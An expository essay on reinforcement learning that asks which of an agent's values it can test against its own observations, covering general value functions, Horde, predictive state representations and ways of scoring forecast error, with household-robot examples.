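# Which parts of an AI's values can be checked against its own observations

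## Agents, observations and what it means to check a value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from the results of their own actions. An agent may be a game-playing program, an industrial controller or a robot. Much of what it learns is facts about its surroundings, which it can test by predicting what its sensors will show, acting, and comparing the result with the prediction. The agent also has values, in at least one sense of the word, but it is less clear to what extent it can test them in the same way. This is partly because researchers use "value" to mean several different things, and partly because an agent's goals may concern matters its sensors never show.

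### The loop of action and observation

An agent receives an observation, acts, and then receives another observation. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, call the full sequence of observations and actions a history. A policy is a rule that turns the history so far into the next action, or into a probability for each possible action. The environment is a rule of the same kind for observations. It can be arbitrarily complicated inside because, as *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out, the agent interacts with it only through actions and observations. From the agent's side, a house or a laboratory amounts to a table of probabilities for the next observation, given the history and the latest action. The probability of a whole history is then the product, over all steps, of the environment's probability for the observation and the policy's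 probability for the action.

In most environments, an agent cannot observe everything. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Sinha and Mahajan (2024) describe in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. The world's state changes in response to actions, and the agent sees only an output that depends on that state. A hidden state is any feature of the world that the agent's current observations do not determine. The traditional way to plan in a POMDP is to calculate a probability for each hidden state given the agent's history. This calculation requires a correct model of how the world works, which an agent that is still learning does not have.

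Reward is a number that scores a moment or an outcome for the agent, and the return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones discounted. In a simulation from *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025), a plant-watering robot receives +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for pouring water on the floor. Suppose it waters a dry plant, then spills, then waters another dry plant, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The return is 1 + 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.81 × 1 = 1.63.

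### Three things called values

A value estimate is a forecast of the return. Suppose the third pour in the example reaches a dry plant only half the time and a wet one otherwise. The return is then either 1.63 or 0.01, and the value of the starting position under that policy is the average, 0.82. No single run will ever produce 0.82, but over many runs the mean return should settle there, and if it settles somewhere else the estimate was wrong. (General value functions extend this kind of forecast from reward to any signal the agent can observe.)

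The reward function, or utility function, is the rule that assigns the scores of +1, −1 and −0.2. The value estimate is a forecast of the score under this rule, so changing the penalty for spilling to −2 changes the estimate even if nothing in the house changes.

Bowling and colleagues ask when a standard can take this numerical form. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories. If these preferences satisfy four classical axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, there is a utility function whose average ranks the distributions in the same order. A fifth axiom, which the paper introduces, allows the utility to be written as a reward for each step plus a discounted remainder. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had conjectured that all goals amount to maximizing an expected sum of rewards. As the paper interprets it, this conjecture holds exactly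 when the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

"Value" can also mean a commitment, a statement of what the agent is to bring about, avoid or do. One might expect to turn any commitment into reward by attaching a penalty to breaches, and often that works. It can fail for limits on averages. Take a robot that must do as much housework as possible while keeping its expected power use within a quota:

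| Plan | Housework score | Power use against quota |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 unit over |
| Y | 3 | exactly on quota |
| Z | 0 | 1 unit under |

The robot must rank Y above X, because X breaks the limit. If a coin flip decides between X and Z, expected housework is 5 and expected power use exactly meets the quota. A coin flip between Y and Z also respects the quota, but expected housework is only 1.5, so the robot must prefer the gamble that includes X. Mixing X and Y with the same third plan, Z, has reversed the robot's preference, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to argue that constrained goals do not always fit the reward hypothesis. There may therefore be no single reward function that represents a commitment, and testing an agent's reward function does not always test its commitments.

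### Scoring histories and scoring the world

If a utility function scores histories, the agent can compute the score of its past from its own log. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent that weighs all computable environments by their simplicity, originally received its reward as part of each observation. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward with a utility function on finite and infinite histories. Some well-defined utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. In the paper's example, the agent should take a particular action at some point, but it always does better by waiting one more step. A continuity condition on the utility function rules out such cases.

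The alternative is to score states of the world, including those that appear in no observation. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives the example of Hibbard's dogs, which are out of sight and quiet, presumably resting in the kitchen. Hibbard wants them to be happy and judges from a mental model, without looking, that they are reasonably happy. An artificial agent can do the same by inferring a model of the environment from its history, then computing utility from the model's states, weighted by their probabilities. If happy dogs score 1, unhappy dogs score 0, and the probability under the model that the dogs are happy is 0.7, the present history has a utility of 0.7.

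That 0.7 depends on the agent's model as well as its history, so a better model might change it to 0.4 even if the agent has seen nothing new. The utility function is also harder to design, because the designer must write it before the agent has learned its model. The designer can only describe the things that matter, such as dogs, and rely on the learned model to contain something that matches the description. Hibbard accepts that this matching may fail.

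### Testable to the agent

Two hypotheses about the world are testable against each other by a given agent if, under some policy available to that agent, they assign different probabilities to its observations. The hypotheses may also disagree about hidden states or unseen rewards. The agent's own choices cannot create a false difference, because the policy contributes the same factors to a history's probability under both hypotheses. These factors cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, leaving only the environment's factors.

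A difference in probability between two hypotheses may take many observations to show. Hibbard works through a toy environment that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, so the observations 1, 0, 1 have probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Under a rival hypothesis of a fair coin, they have probability 0.125, so they hardly favour either hypothesis. But a sequence of a hundred observations, eighty of them 1s, is more than 200 million times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the fair coin. If the rival had also specified 0.8, the two probabilities would have stayed equal however many observations were made.

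The definition requires only that a suitable policy exist. The agent may not know which policy it is, and may have good reason not to follow it if the experiment is expensive or ruins the thing it measures. This is looser than Rudolf Carnap's definition in *Testability and Meaning* (1936). He called a sentence testable if we know a method of testing it, and confirmable if we know under what conditions it would be confirmed. A sentence is confirmable but not testable when we would recognize the events that would settle it but have no way to produce them. Under the definition used here, waiting counts as a policy, so a claim that some future event might settle is testable to an agent that can wait and watch for that event.

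Vanessa Kosoy, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, builds a formal theory on the related idea that two states can have different rewards only if experiments can tell them apart statistically.

### Four grades

The agent *observes* some quantities *directly*. The reward either arrives with the observation or can be computed from the history by a fixed calculation. Strictly, the agent observes a reading, and a claim about what that reading measures may belong to a lower grade.

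Other quantities are unobserved but *open to some experiment*. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a small world in which a button switches the monitoring of reward on and off. With monitoring on, the agent sees its reward but incurs a penalty. With monitoring off, it still earns the reward but does not see it. The best policy is to walk to the rightmost cell without pressing the button, but an agent can learn this only by pressing the button first. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives another example, in which a human supervisor hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The agent no longer sees any reward, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

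A claim may also be *implied by tested laws but impossible to test directly*. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon into the void between superclusters of galaxies. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a time comes after which nothing that happens to the photon can ever affect the sender. "It still exists" and "it vanished at that moment" then give the same probabilities to everything the sender could observe, so by the definition above they can't be tested against each other. Yudkowsky still thinks we should believe the photon continues to exist, because the evidence supports a short set of physical laws that entail it, while the photon's disappearance would need an extra law that no evidence supports.

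One reader objected in a comment on the essay that people who disagree about this expect exactly the same experiences, so they have nothing to argue about. But beliefs also guide decisions. In Yudkowsky's second example, a spaceship will found a colony too far away ever to send a message back. Whether the launch is worth the effort depends on whether the colonists will exist, and somebody has to decide before the ship leaves. The support for believing they will exist is still weaker than a test would give, because it depends on a preference for simpler laws. An agent that weighed theories differently could see all the same data and disagree.

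The remaining claims are those *without any bearing on observation*, which no experiment can test and no tested law can settle. Kosoy gives a toy world in which every moment looks the same to the agent. Under one hypothesis it should always take one action, under the other it should always take the other, and nothing it does will reveal which hypothesis is true. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives a more concrete example. Going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe the result of going left. The paper's agent assumes the worst and takes the gold, and it would do so even if the chest were there. Its caution lets it choose without knowing what is on the left, but doesn't help it find out. Mohammedalamen and Bowling describe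 the extreme case, which the literature calls "hopeless". If rewards are never observable, every policy is the best one for some reward function that the agent cannot rule out.

A claim's grade depends on the agent, so some claims will change grade if the agent gets a new sensor or a longer memory.

### The agent and the outside examiner

An engineer, a regulator or a person who lives with a robot does not observe the same things as the robot. Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, where the agent can compute the reward from what it observes, from objective goals, where the preferences belong to a designer who may observe more than the agent does. The designer may therefore be able to check directly a value that the agent has to guess.

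An examiner can also experiment on the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that agents and environments have the same mathematical form, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns any agent into an environment. The same definition of testing therefore applies to the examiner. The robot is the examiner's environment, the situations the examiner stages are the actions, and the robot's behavior is the observations. The examiner may be able to reset the robot and run the same evening twenty times, whereas the robot has only one history to use as evidence. But if the robot is alone in the house and nobody keeps its logs, it has the only record of what it did.

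### A household robot

Picture a robot that shares a house with one resident. It has wheels, a camera, a microphone, a battery gauge and a watering can, and its makers have given it five commitments:

1. Keep its battery above 20 per cent.
2. Never enter the bedroom at night.
3. Keep the plants watered in a room without sensors.
4. Cause the resident no distress.
5. Leave nobody worse off than if it had not acted.

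A designer could type all five into the same file in a minute, but they differ in how the robot, or anyone else, could check them.

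## Knowledge stated as testable predictions

Richard Sutton wrote in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge "only to the extent that it ...". He based this rule for designing AI on the fact that typing a sentence into a robot's memory takes a minute, but finding out whether the sentence is true may take months.

Sutton argued for this verification principle because large stores of knowledge are hard to maintain. They all contain errors, and their entries interact in ways that nobody foresaw. If the system cannot find the errors, people have to, so the store cannot grow beyond what those people can monitor and understand. Sutton's slogan was "Never program anything bigger than your head". One system he criticized was CYC, a huge database of common-sense facts that people enter by hand. Such a database can hold the sentence "birds have wings",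 but it cannot check the sentence by observing birds. Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, recalls that the CYC project once asked visitors to its website to confirm that most canes are heavier than most bed pillows.

The argument doesn't fully support the principle, because it explains why a system's unchecked knowledge stays small but not why the system couldn't have any. A robot with five typed commitments that its owner reviews once a year is far below the limit. Most programs also check some of what they know and use the rest unchecked. The chess computer Deep Blue tested each possible move by searching through the positions it led to, but it scored those positions with a function that people had tuned and that it never assessed. The backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own scoring function. Such a function is a value estimate,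 so TD-Gammon was already checking one part of its values.

Sutton still holds this view. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described an agent's life as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. He said the agent's knowledge is about what will follow in that stream if it takes some action, or which events come after which, so the agent can test its knowledge "by comparing it to the stream".

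Sutton and Patel spend much of the interview disputing whether large language models, which learn to continue text, know anything in this sense. Sutton thinks they predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that an unexpected reply does not change them. Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if asked, and that it is trained by guessing the next piece of text and adjusting when the guess is wrong. Sutton answered that the next piece of text is what the model should say, not what happens in response. Patel seems right about training, where the text includes other people's replies and the model does adjust to them. Sutton's point holds better after training, if the model's parameters no longer change. A surprising reply may then affect what the model writes for the rest of the conversation, but not what it predicts in the next one. Its predictions are still as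 testable as before, but someone else has to correct its errors, which is the burden Sutton complained of in 2001.

### Options

To check a sentence against the stream, an agent needs the sentence in terms of things it can do and sense. Single motor commands are too short for most purposes. Nobody would describe the way to the kitchen as a list of wheel turns. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced a larger unit, the option, which has three parts:

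- an initiation set, which contains the states where the option can start;
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

In one example, a robot docks with its battery charger. The option can start wherever the charger is in sight, its policy steers the robot to the charger, and the option ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. A single action also counts as an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can plan with wheel turns and whole trips to the charger in the same calculation.

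The stopping condition makes some everyday knowledge much easier to state. Sutton (2000) gives the example of a bus that is certain to come between 12:00 and 1:00. Sutton states this as a prediction that if someone waits at the corner until the bus arrives, the clock will then read 1:00 or earlier. Anyone can check this by waiting there, and the prediction doesn't specify when the bus is most likely to come. One could instead list a one-in-six chance of the bus arriving in each ten-minute slot, but the list would omit the fact that if no bus has come by 12:55, it is certain to come in the next five minutes.

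### General value functions

An option specifies how to behave. For a prediction, the agent also needs something to measure along the way. A general value function, or GVF, predicts the discounted sum of a signal that the agent can observe. Its ingredients are a policy π, a cumulant c (the signal to add up) and a discount γ, which can differ from state to state. If the agent starts in state s and follows π, the value is

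v(s) = E[c₁ + γ₁c₂ + γ₁γ₂c₃ + …]

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, c₁ is the signal on the first step, and γ₁ is the discount in the state where that step ends. A discount of zero ends the sum. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) interprets the discount as a stopping rule, with 1 − γ as the probability of stopping on arrival in a state. The agent carries on after the sum stops. For example, a racer's spouse may prefer to predict how long it will be until the racer comes home for dinner, rather than until the race ends.

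For example, a robot rolls one cell per step along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a charging dock at the end. The cumulant is 1 on the step that reaches the dock and 0 on every other step. The discount is 0.9 in the corridor and 0 at the dock.

| Starting cell | Value of the docking signal | Number of steps to the dock |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 | 3 |
| B | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 2 |
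| C | 1 | 1 |

Under the stopping interpretation, the robot has a one in ten chance of being interrupted each time it enters a new cell, and a 0.81 chance of getting from A to the dock. The last column shows a different GVF, with a cumulant of 1 on every step and no discounting before the dock. A single trip gives the robot evidence about both GVFs.

The household robot's commitment to keep its battery above 20 per cent also fits this form. The cumulant is 1 when the gauge first drops below 20 per cent and 0 otherwise, and the sum stops at that point or when the robot reaches the dock, with no discounting before then. The GVF is then the probability that the robot will break its commitment before it next charges, under a given policy.

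Reward is one possible cumulant, so an ordinary value function is a special case. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary" and might be winning for a chess player or something to do with nuts for a squirrel. The same learning methods work for either, and for signals that nobody wants to maximize, such as the number of bumps on the way to the kitchen. In every case, Sutton and colleagues call an estimate accurate to the extent that its values match the true function's. This gives the robot a notion of truth that needs no human judge. They add that one can rarely measure the mismatch exactly. The true function is an average over possible futures, and the robot experiences only one at a time.

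A forecast of reward can contain a lot of factual knowledge. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studies an agent trained in Crafter, a simulated world where it collects materials and makes tools. The researchers changed only one feature of an observed state at a time and recorded how the agent's predicted value changed. The results showed that, after long training, the value function had learned how the world worked. It also depended heavily on the agent's inventory, which served as a measure of progress through an episode with a finite amount of reward. But the value function combines all this knowledge into one number, so if the agent expected a return of 5 and got 3, the error doesn't show which of its beliefs was wrong. An agent with a separate GVF for each belief can often identify the wrong one.

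### One update by hand

The most direct way to check a forecast is to follow the policy to the end and compare the forecast with the actual sum. This is slow if the trip takes hours, and the agent learns nothing if it has to turn back halfway. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, lets the agent learn at every step. It relies on the relation that a state's value equals, on average, the next signal plus the discounted value of the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks this relation among the deepest ideas in the field. In the corridor, it gives A a value of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

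Suppose the robot's estimate for A is 0.5, and its estimate for B is already correct at 0.9. It rolls from A to B and receives a signal of 0.

1. The target for A is the signal plus the discounted estimate for B: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
2. The error is the target minus the old estimate: 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.
3. With a step size of 0.5, the robot corrects half of the error: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.655.

Two more moves from A to B would bring the estimate to 0.7325 and then to about 0.771. The robot doesn't have to go on to the dock for any of these updates. Sutton gave Patel a similar example from chess. A player who takes a piece becomes more confident of winning, and this rise in confidence immediately reinforces the move, long before the game ends.

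The target can be wrong because it contains another estimate. If the robot's estimate for B were 0.4, the target for A would be 0.36, and the update would lower A's estimate from 0.5 to 0.43, further from the true 0.81. In this corridor, only the number at the dock doesn't depend on another estimate, so accuracy has to spread backward from there to C, then B, then A, over repeated trips. Sutton, Precup and Singh note that the equations for all the states together have just one solution, the true values. The robot's estimates are therefore correct if they satisfy the relation everywhere, but agreement between two neighbouring cells is only weak evidence that their estimates are correct.

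### Learning about behaviour the agent is not following

A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but it may need forecasts about thousands of others. Off-policy learning lets it use data from the policy it follows, called the behaviour policy, to learn about another, called the target policy.

Suppose the robot tosses a coin in each cell of the corridor, rolling forward on heads and returning home on tails. It can use these trips to estimate the value of always rolling forward from A, a target policy it has never adopted. Only one trip in eight reaches the dock, because the robot needs three heads in a row. The target policy would reach the dock every time, so a successful trip is eight times as probable under that policy as under the coin. The robot therefore gives each successful trip a weight of 8 and every other trip a weight of 0. The average over all trips is then 1/8 × 8 × 0.81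 = 0.81, which is the correct value of the target policy.

This method is called importance sampling. Marlos Machado, in lecture slides for a course at the University of Alberta, notes that the weights do not depend on how the environment works. The environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio and cancel, just as the policy's probabilities cancel when an agent compares two hypotheses about the world. The robot can therefore calculate the weights from its two policies, even if it knows nothing about the corridor.

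In every state, the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking any action the target policy might take. *Lecture 20*, a set of slides from McGill University, calls this condition coverage, and notes that the behaviour policy must therefore be random wherever it differs from the target. A robot that never rolls forward from C cannot learn what lies beyond C. Even with coverage, learning can be slow. If the corridor had ten cells, only one trip in 1,024 would count, and it would have a weight of 1,024, so the estimate would vary widely until the robot had made many trips.

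Temporal-difference methods reduce this problem because they can learn from incomplete runs of a behavior. The robot can learn about rolling forward from any step forward from B, whatever it did before or does next. In Ring's example, a robot on its way to the kitchen improves its estimate of the distance to the nearest wall whenever it happens to step toward that wall.

An agent can predict what would happen if it behaved a certain way from now on, without having to do so. It needs experience with each part of the behaviour, and it must assume that what it learned from the parts still holds when they are combined in a full run. This assumption can fail if the agent's state leaves something out. Suppose a resident tolerates one late-night visit to the kitchen by a robot, but locks the door after three in a row. A robot that has made only scattered visits, and keeps no count of them, will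 wrongly predict that the door will be open. The prediction also covers only the future, not what would have happened yesterday if the robot had acted differently.

### Horde

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues tried this on a robot called the Critterbot, which had sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby objects, and could drive into walls for hours without damage. Their architecture, Horde, consists of many small learners called demons, each of which learns one GVF from the same stream of data.

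In one experiment, the robot repeatedly drove toward a wall, reversed and rested, while a demon predicted the time to impact in steps of about 30 milliseconds. The researchers compared its predictions with the actual times for three ranges of the front proximity sensor and found the predictions accurate. Strictly, the demon predicted how many steps would pass before an infrared reading crossed a threshold, and the researchers interpreted that crossing as a sign of a wall.

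Another demon predicted how long the wheels would take to stop after spinning at full speed. The robot started on carpet. The researchers suspended it in the air after 338 visits to the high-speed region and put it on a wood floor after 534. The demon adjusted its prediction after each change without being given any information about floors. Sutton wanted machines to maintain their own knowledge in this way.

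Another experiment tested whether demons could learn from behaviour other than their own. The robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random, with a 50 per cent bias toward repeating its last action. Eight demons each used this data to learn how to maximize a different sensor reading. Training lasted 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each, or a little under three hours. To score a demon, the researchers paused the learning and gave it control for 250 steps, ten times from each of three starting angles. All eight demons performed close to the best possible level. A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so training the eight one after another would have taken about 200,000 steps.

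In the last experiment, the robot wandered at random around a pen with a bright light on one side for 61,200 steps, or about 8.5 hours. A demon then learned from the recorded data how to maximize the reading of the front light sensor. When the researchers placed the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from the light, it typically turned at once and drove toward it. The robot had never made such a trip while wandering, but the demon was able to combine parts of its random behaviour into one.

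The experiments show that a robot can learn and correct such forecasts on real hardware, but the forecasts were short-term and concerned signals that its sensors measured directly. Horde could run thousands of demons in real time on laptop computers. In earlier work by White, Modayil and Sutton, a robot had learned thousands of forecasts accurately, but only about one policy at a time. Their paper *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) addressed that limitation.

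### State as a set of predictions

A GVF gives a value for each state, but most agents can't see the state they are in. Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), proposed representing the state as a set of predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "press the button, see a light, press again, see no light". The prediction for a test is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for any other test, so an agent that has these predictions needs no other record of its past.

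Their example is a row of five positions, which the agent cannot see. A "float" action moves the system one place left or right at random, or leaves it where it is if it would run off the end. A "reset" action sends it to the rightmost position. The agent always observes 0, except that it observes 1 if it resets when the system is already at the right. The chance of seeing a 1 depends on how many floats there have been since the last reset:

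| Floats since the last reset | Chance that a reset shows 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.375 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.3125 |
| Very many | close to 0.2 |

An agent that remembers only its last ten steps will eventually lose count of the floats. With a predictive representation, it can always tell how far along the sequence it is from just two numbers, the chance of a 1 if it resets now and the chance if it floats once and then resets. Straight after a reset, these are 1 and 0.5. After one float they are 0.5 and 0.5, and after two they are 0.5 and 0.375.

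Littman and colleagues prove that if a POMDP with n hidden states can model a system, at most n tests are needed, and the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of the predictions for those. This is because each test has a probability of success from each hidden state, which gives a list of n numbers. At most n such lists can be independent of each other, so any further list is a weighted combination of them. In the example, predicting with weighted sums requires five tests, one for each hidden position. Two tests are enough only with a more complicated rule for updating the predictions.

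This allows an agent to replace hidden states with experiments, but the replacement can lose distinctions its values depend on. If every test has the same probability from two hidden states, the representation treats them as one. Suppose Hibbard's dogs were happy in one state and unhappy in the other, and no test could ever tell the difference. A utility function defined on hidden states might score the two differently, but one defined only on predictions would have to give them the same score.

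*General Value Function Networks* (2018) combines predictive state with GVFs by requiring a recurrent neural network to use GVF predictions as its internal state, which it carries from one step to the next. Ordinarily, the numbers in that state have no set meaning. The requirement also makes the network more robust to train, because the usual method can be very sensitive to how far back in time the training looks.

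### From a touch sensor to a floor plan

Ring tries to get from infrared readings to knowledge about houses by making predictions about predictions. For example, Ring equates the sentence "my keys are in my pocket" with the prediction "if I put my hand in my pocket, I will detect my keys". Ring generalizes this into the predictive knowledge hypothesis, which holds that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own sensations and actions. The idea has older roots in philosophy. Ring cites William James, who held that telling two things apart means being able to do the same things to both and observe different results. After James, C. I. Lewis analysed statements about objects into conditionals similar to Ring's.

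Ring imagines a round robot that has a camera and a finger with a touch sensor at its tip. It can roll forward or backward, turn 30 degrees left or right, and extend its finger. Ring scrambles the camera's pixels, so the robot starts with no information that they form an image. An existing forecast can help build the next layer by serving as an input to other estimates, as the signal that a new forecast predicts, or as the quantity that a new option learns to maximize.

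| Layer | What the robot predicts | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The touch reading if it extends its finger | Something is in front |
| 2–3 | The layer 1 forecast after one or more turns | Something is within reach in a given direction |
| 4 | The layer 1 forecast after turning to find something to touch | Something is next to the robot |
| 5–6 | Steps forward until the layer 4 forecast is high, in each direction | Distance to obstacles |
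| 7 | How far it can roll with something staying close on one side | A wall |
| 8–9 | Steps to a place beside such a wall | Distance to walls |
| 10 | Combinations of wall distances on different sides | A room or a hallway |
| 11 | Obstacles close on both sides, and a room a few steps ahead | A doorway |

A twelfth layer, which Ring only sketches, would distinguish kitchens from living rooms by how the robot can get from one to the other. The layers up to the doorway layer contain 47 forecasts, all ultimately about the single touch sensor. The forecasts also cover places the camera isn't facing. If an obstacle behind the robot disappears, the robot keeps forecasting the obstacle until it turns round and sees that the obstacle is gone, then corrects its map.

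Ring's thought experiment generously assumes that the robot has had all the experience it needs and that its learning system finds any pattern that is there. Ring also wrote every forecast by hand. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that forecasts can express "room" and "doorway", but gives little reason to expect that a robot would arrive at them by itself. Ring hopes the same method might one day extend to historical and mathematical facts, but offers no layers for those.

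Ring leaves open how an agent should choose what to predict. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, the agent discovers its own GVFs and uses them to help it learn a main task. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) describes the same approach for trading. When the main task guides the choice, the agent's reward affects which facts it learns, but not whether those facts are true.

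### A book on the table

Sutton (2001) notes that "there is a book on the table" is easy to say, but even a small part of its verification is complicated to write down, such as what a robot would see and feel as it picked up the book. Sutton also warns that a link to the senses is not enough. A robot may use its camera to recognize doorways and still have no way to notice a mistake. If it can't get through a doorway it has labelled, it needs to treat the failure as evidence against the label. Similarly, a robot that can measure its success at sitting can correct its own idea of a chair, or at least of a "sittable thing".

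If the household robot had an arm, it could have an option that starts when the table is within reach, moves the gripper to the object, and stops when the gripper has lifted something or twenty seconds have passed. The cumulant is 1 at the end if the gripper registers a weight. Another option opens the object, with a cumulant of 1 if the camera then detects pages. From the hallway, the robot can predict what it will forecast for these options once it reaches the table, as Ring's robot does with walls. If it predicts pages and finds a box of chocolates, it can correct its idea of what a book looks like without the resident's help.

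But a forecast can still fail when the sentence is true. A glossy cover may slip out of the gripper, so that the lifting forecast fails although the book is there. The robot can test its grip on other objects, but that relies on further beliefs about those objects. The forecasts can also come true when there is no book, since a hollow dummy with a few real pages glued inside would pass both tests. If the robot added a test for reading the last page, someone could build a dummy that passed that too. No short list of forecasts is equivalent to the sentence, and even a robot whose forecasts all come true may have made them for the wrong reasons.

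Ring's claim that all knowledge is private also makes it hard to explain why different robots' forecasts can fail together. A robot with only a camera can't lift anything, so its forecasts about the book differ from those of a robot with an arm. On Ring's view, the two robots have different pieces of knowledge that happen to go with the same sentence. But if the resident takes the book away, both robots' forecasts go wrong at the same moment. The obvious explanation is that both were about the book. Without the objective world, which Ring calls a convenient hypothesis, the simultaneous failure looks like a coincidence.

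Claims about the past are even harder to express as testable predictions. Suppose the table is now empty, and the resident asks whether there was a book on it last night. The robot has no option that starts last night. It can look for an outline in the dust or ask a visitor who was there, but this only tests its predictions about the dust and the visitor.

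## Why an accurate prediction may not be knowledge

An agent with thousands of forecasts needs to know which to rely on, and no person will have time to check them all. The agent can keep a running score of how wrong each forecast has been, but both of the main scoring methods can give a better score to a forecast that predicts nothing than to a useful one.

### Two ways to keep score

The simpler score is the empirical return error, the gap between a forecast and the discounted sum of the signals that followed. The agent stores its recent signals in a buffer until it has enough to calculate that sum.

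This score includes error from chance as well as from bad forecasting. Even the plant-watering robot's correct forecast of 0.82 would be off by 0.81 every time, because each run returned either 1.63 or 0.01. The buffer also covers only the states the agent visited and the policy it followed.

White and colleagues dealt with the policy problem by interrupting their robot as it learned 795 forecasts, which covered 53 sensors, five policies and three time scales. About every five seconds, on average, the robot stopped learning and followed one of the policies for five seconds so that the researchers could compare the forecasts with what happened. These tests took half of a 7.3-hour run. They would take too long for a robot with a thousand policies, so the researchers looked for a score that the robot could calculate without following the policies.

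Adam White later developed this idea into RUPEE, the Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate. The agent's forecast is a weighted sum of features, which are the numbers it uses to describe its situation. RUPEE estimates how much of the recent temporal-difference error the agent could still remove by changing the weights. The formula is

RUPEE = √|h · avg(δe)|

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, e is a fading record of which features were recently active, avg is a running average, and h is a second set of weights that the learning algorithm maintains. A RUPEE near zero means the forecast is about as good as its features allow.

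But an agent's features may limit how accurate its forecasts can be. Suppose an agent has to forecast whether the next signal will be 0 or 1, each of which occurs half the time, and its only feature is a constant. It must then give the same forecast on every step. If it settles on 0.5, it is wrong by 0.5 each time. The errors in the two directions cancel, so no change to its one weight would help, and the projected error is zero.

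### An estimator that copies

*What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) compares two imperfect estimators of a signal that switches from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and switches back, with a discount of 0.3. One estimator rises before the signal rises and falls before it falls, though its values are somewhat off. The other just repeats the last signal it received, yet it has the lower total error.

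For example, suppose the pulse lasts twenty steps and the anticipating estimator always gives 60 per cent of the correct value. Forecasts are scaled so that a signal that stays at 1 has a correct forecast of 1.

| Moment | Signal | Correct forecast | Copying | Anticipating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps before the pulse | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| One step before the pulse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tenth step of the pulse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
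| Last step of the pulse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total error, all steps | | | about 2.9 | 8 |

The copying estimator's errors nearly all fall within a step or two of a change, which is when a forecast would be most useful. If the signal stood for a collision, this estimator's output would rise only after the crash. A longer pulse would make the comparison more misleading, because it would increase only the anticipating estimator's total error.

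A perfect forecast would still beat both, so the example is an objection to ranking imperfect forecasts by their total error, not to accuracy itself. But an agent in a complicated world has only imperfect forecasts to rank.

The problem also appears in real data. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, used recordings of a person operating a robotic arm. Two learners with the same algorithm and settings but different features forecast the angle of the elbow motor over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. The forecast that followed the elbow's movement had a lower error than the one that preceded it. Engineers use forecasts like these to help control bionic limbs, and a forecast that lags behind the movement is of little use for that.

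### Touch, touch-left and touch-right

In Ring's scheme, forecasts about walls and rooms are built on forecasts about touch. Kearney and colleagues tested what happens to the upper layers if the bottom one only copies. They put an agent in a pen of 30 by 30 blocks in Minecraft. It received 100 randomly chosen pixels from its camera image and a signal for whether it was touching something. As in Ring's first layers, "touch" was a forecast of whether the agent would touch something if it reached out, and "touch-left" and "touch-right" were forecasts of what the "touch" forecast would be after a turn left or right.

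The researchers built two versions of this network with the same policies, cumulants and discounts. The touch forecast had a rich set of features in one version and only a constant in the other. With only a constant, the agent had a single number for the whole pen, which rose after it felt a wall and fell after it felt nothing. The touch-left and touch-right forecasts had adequate features in both versions.

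Each version ran in 30 trials of 250,000 steps. The copying touch forecast accumulated less error, as measured by RUPEE, than the one that anticipated walls. This fits the arithmetic, since errors in opposite directions cancel when the feature is constant.

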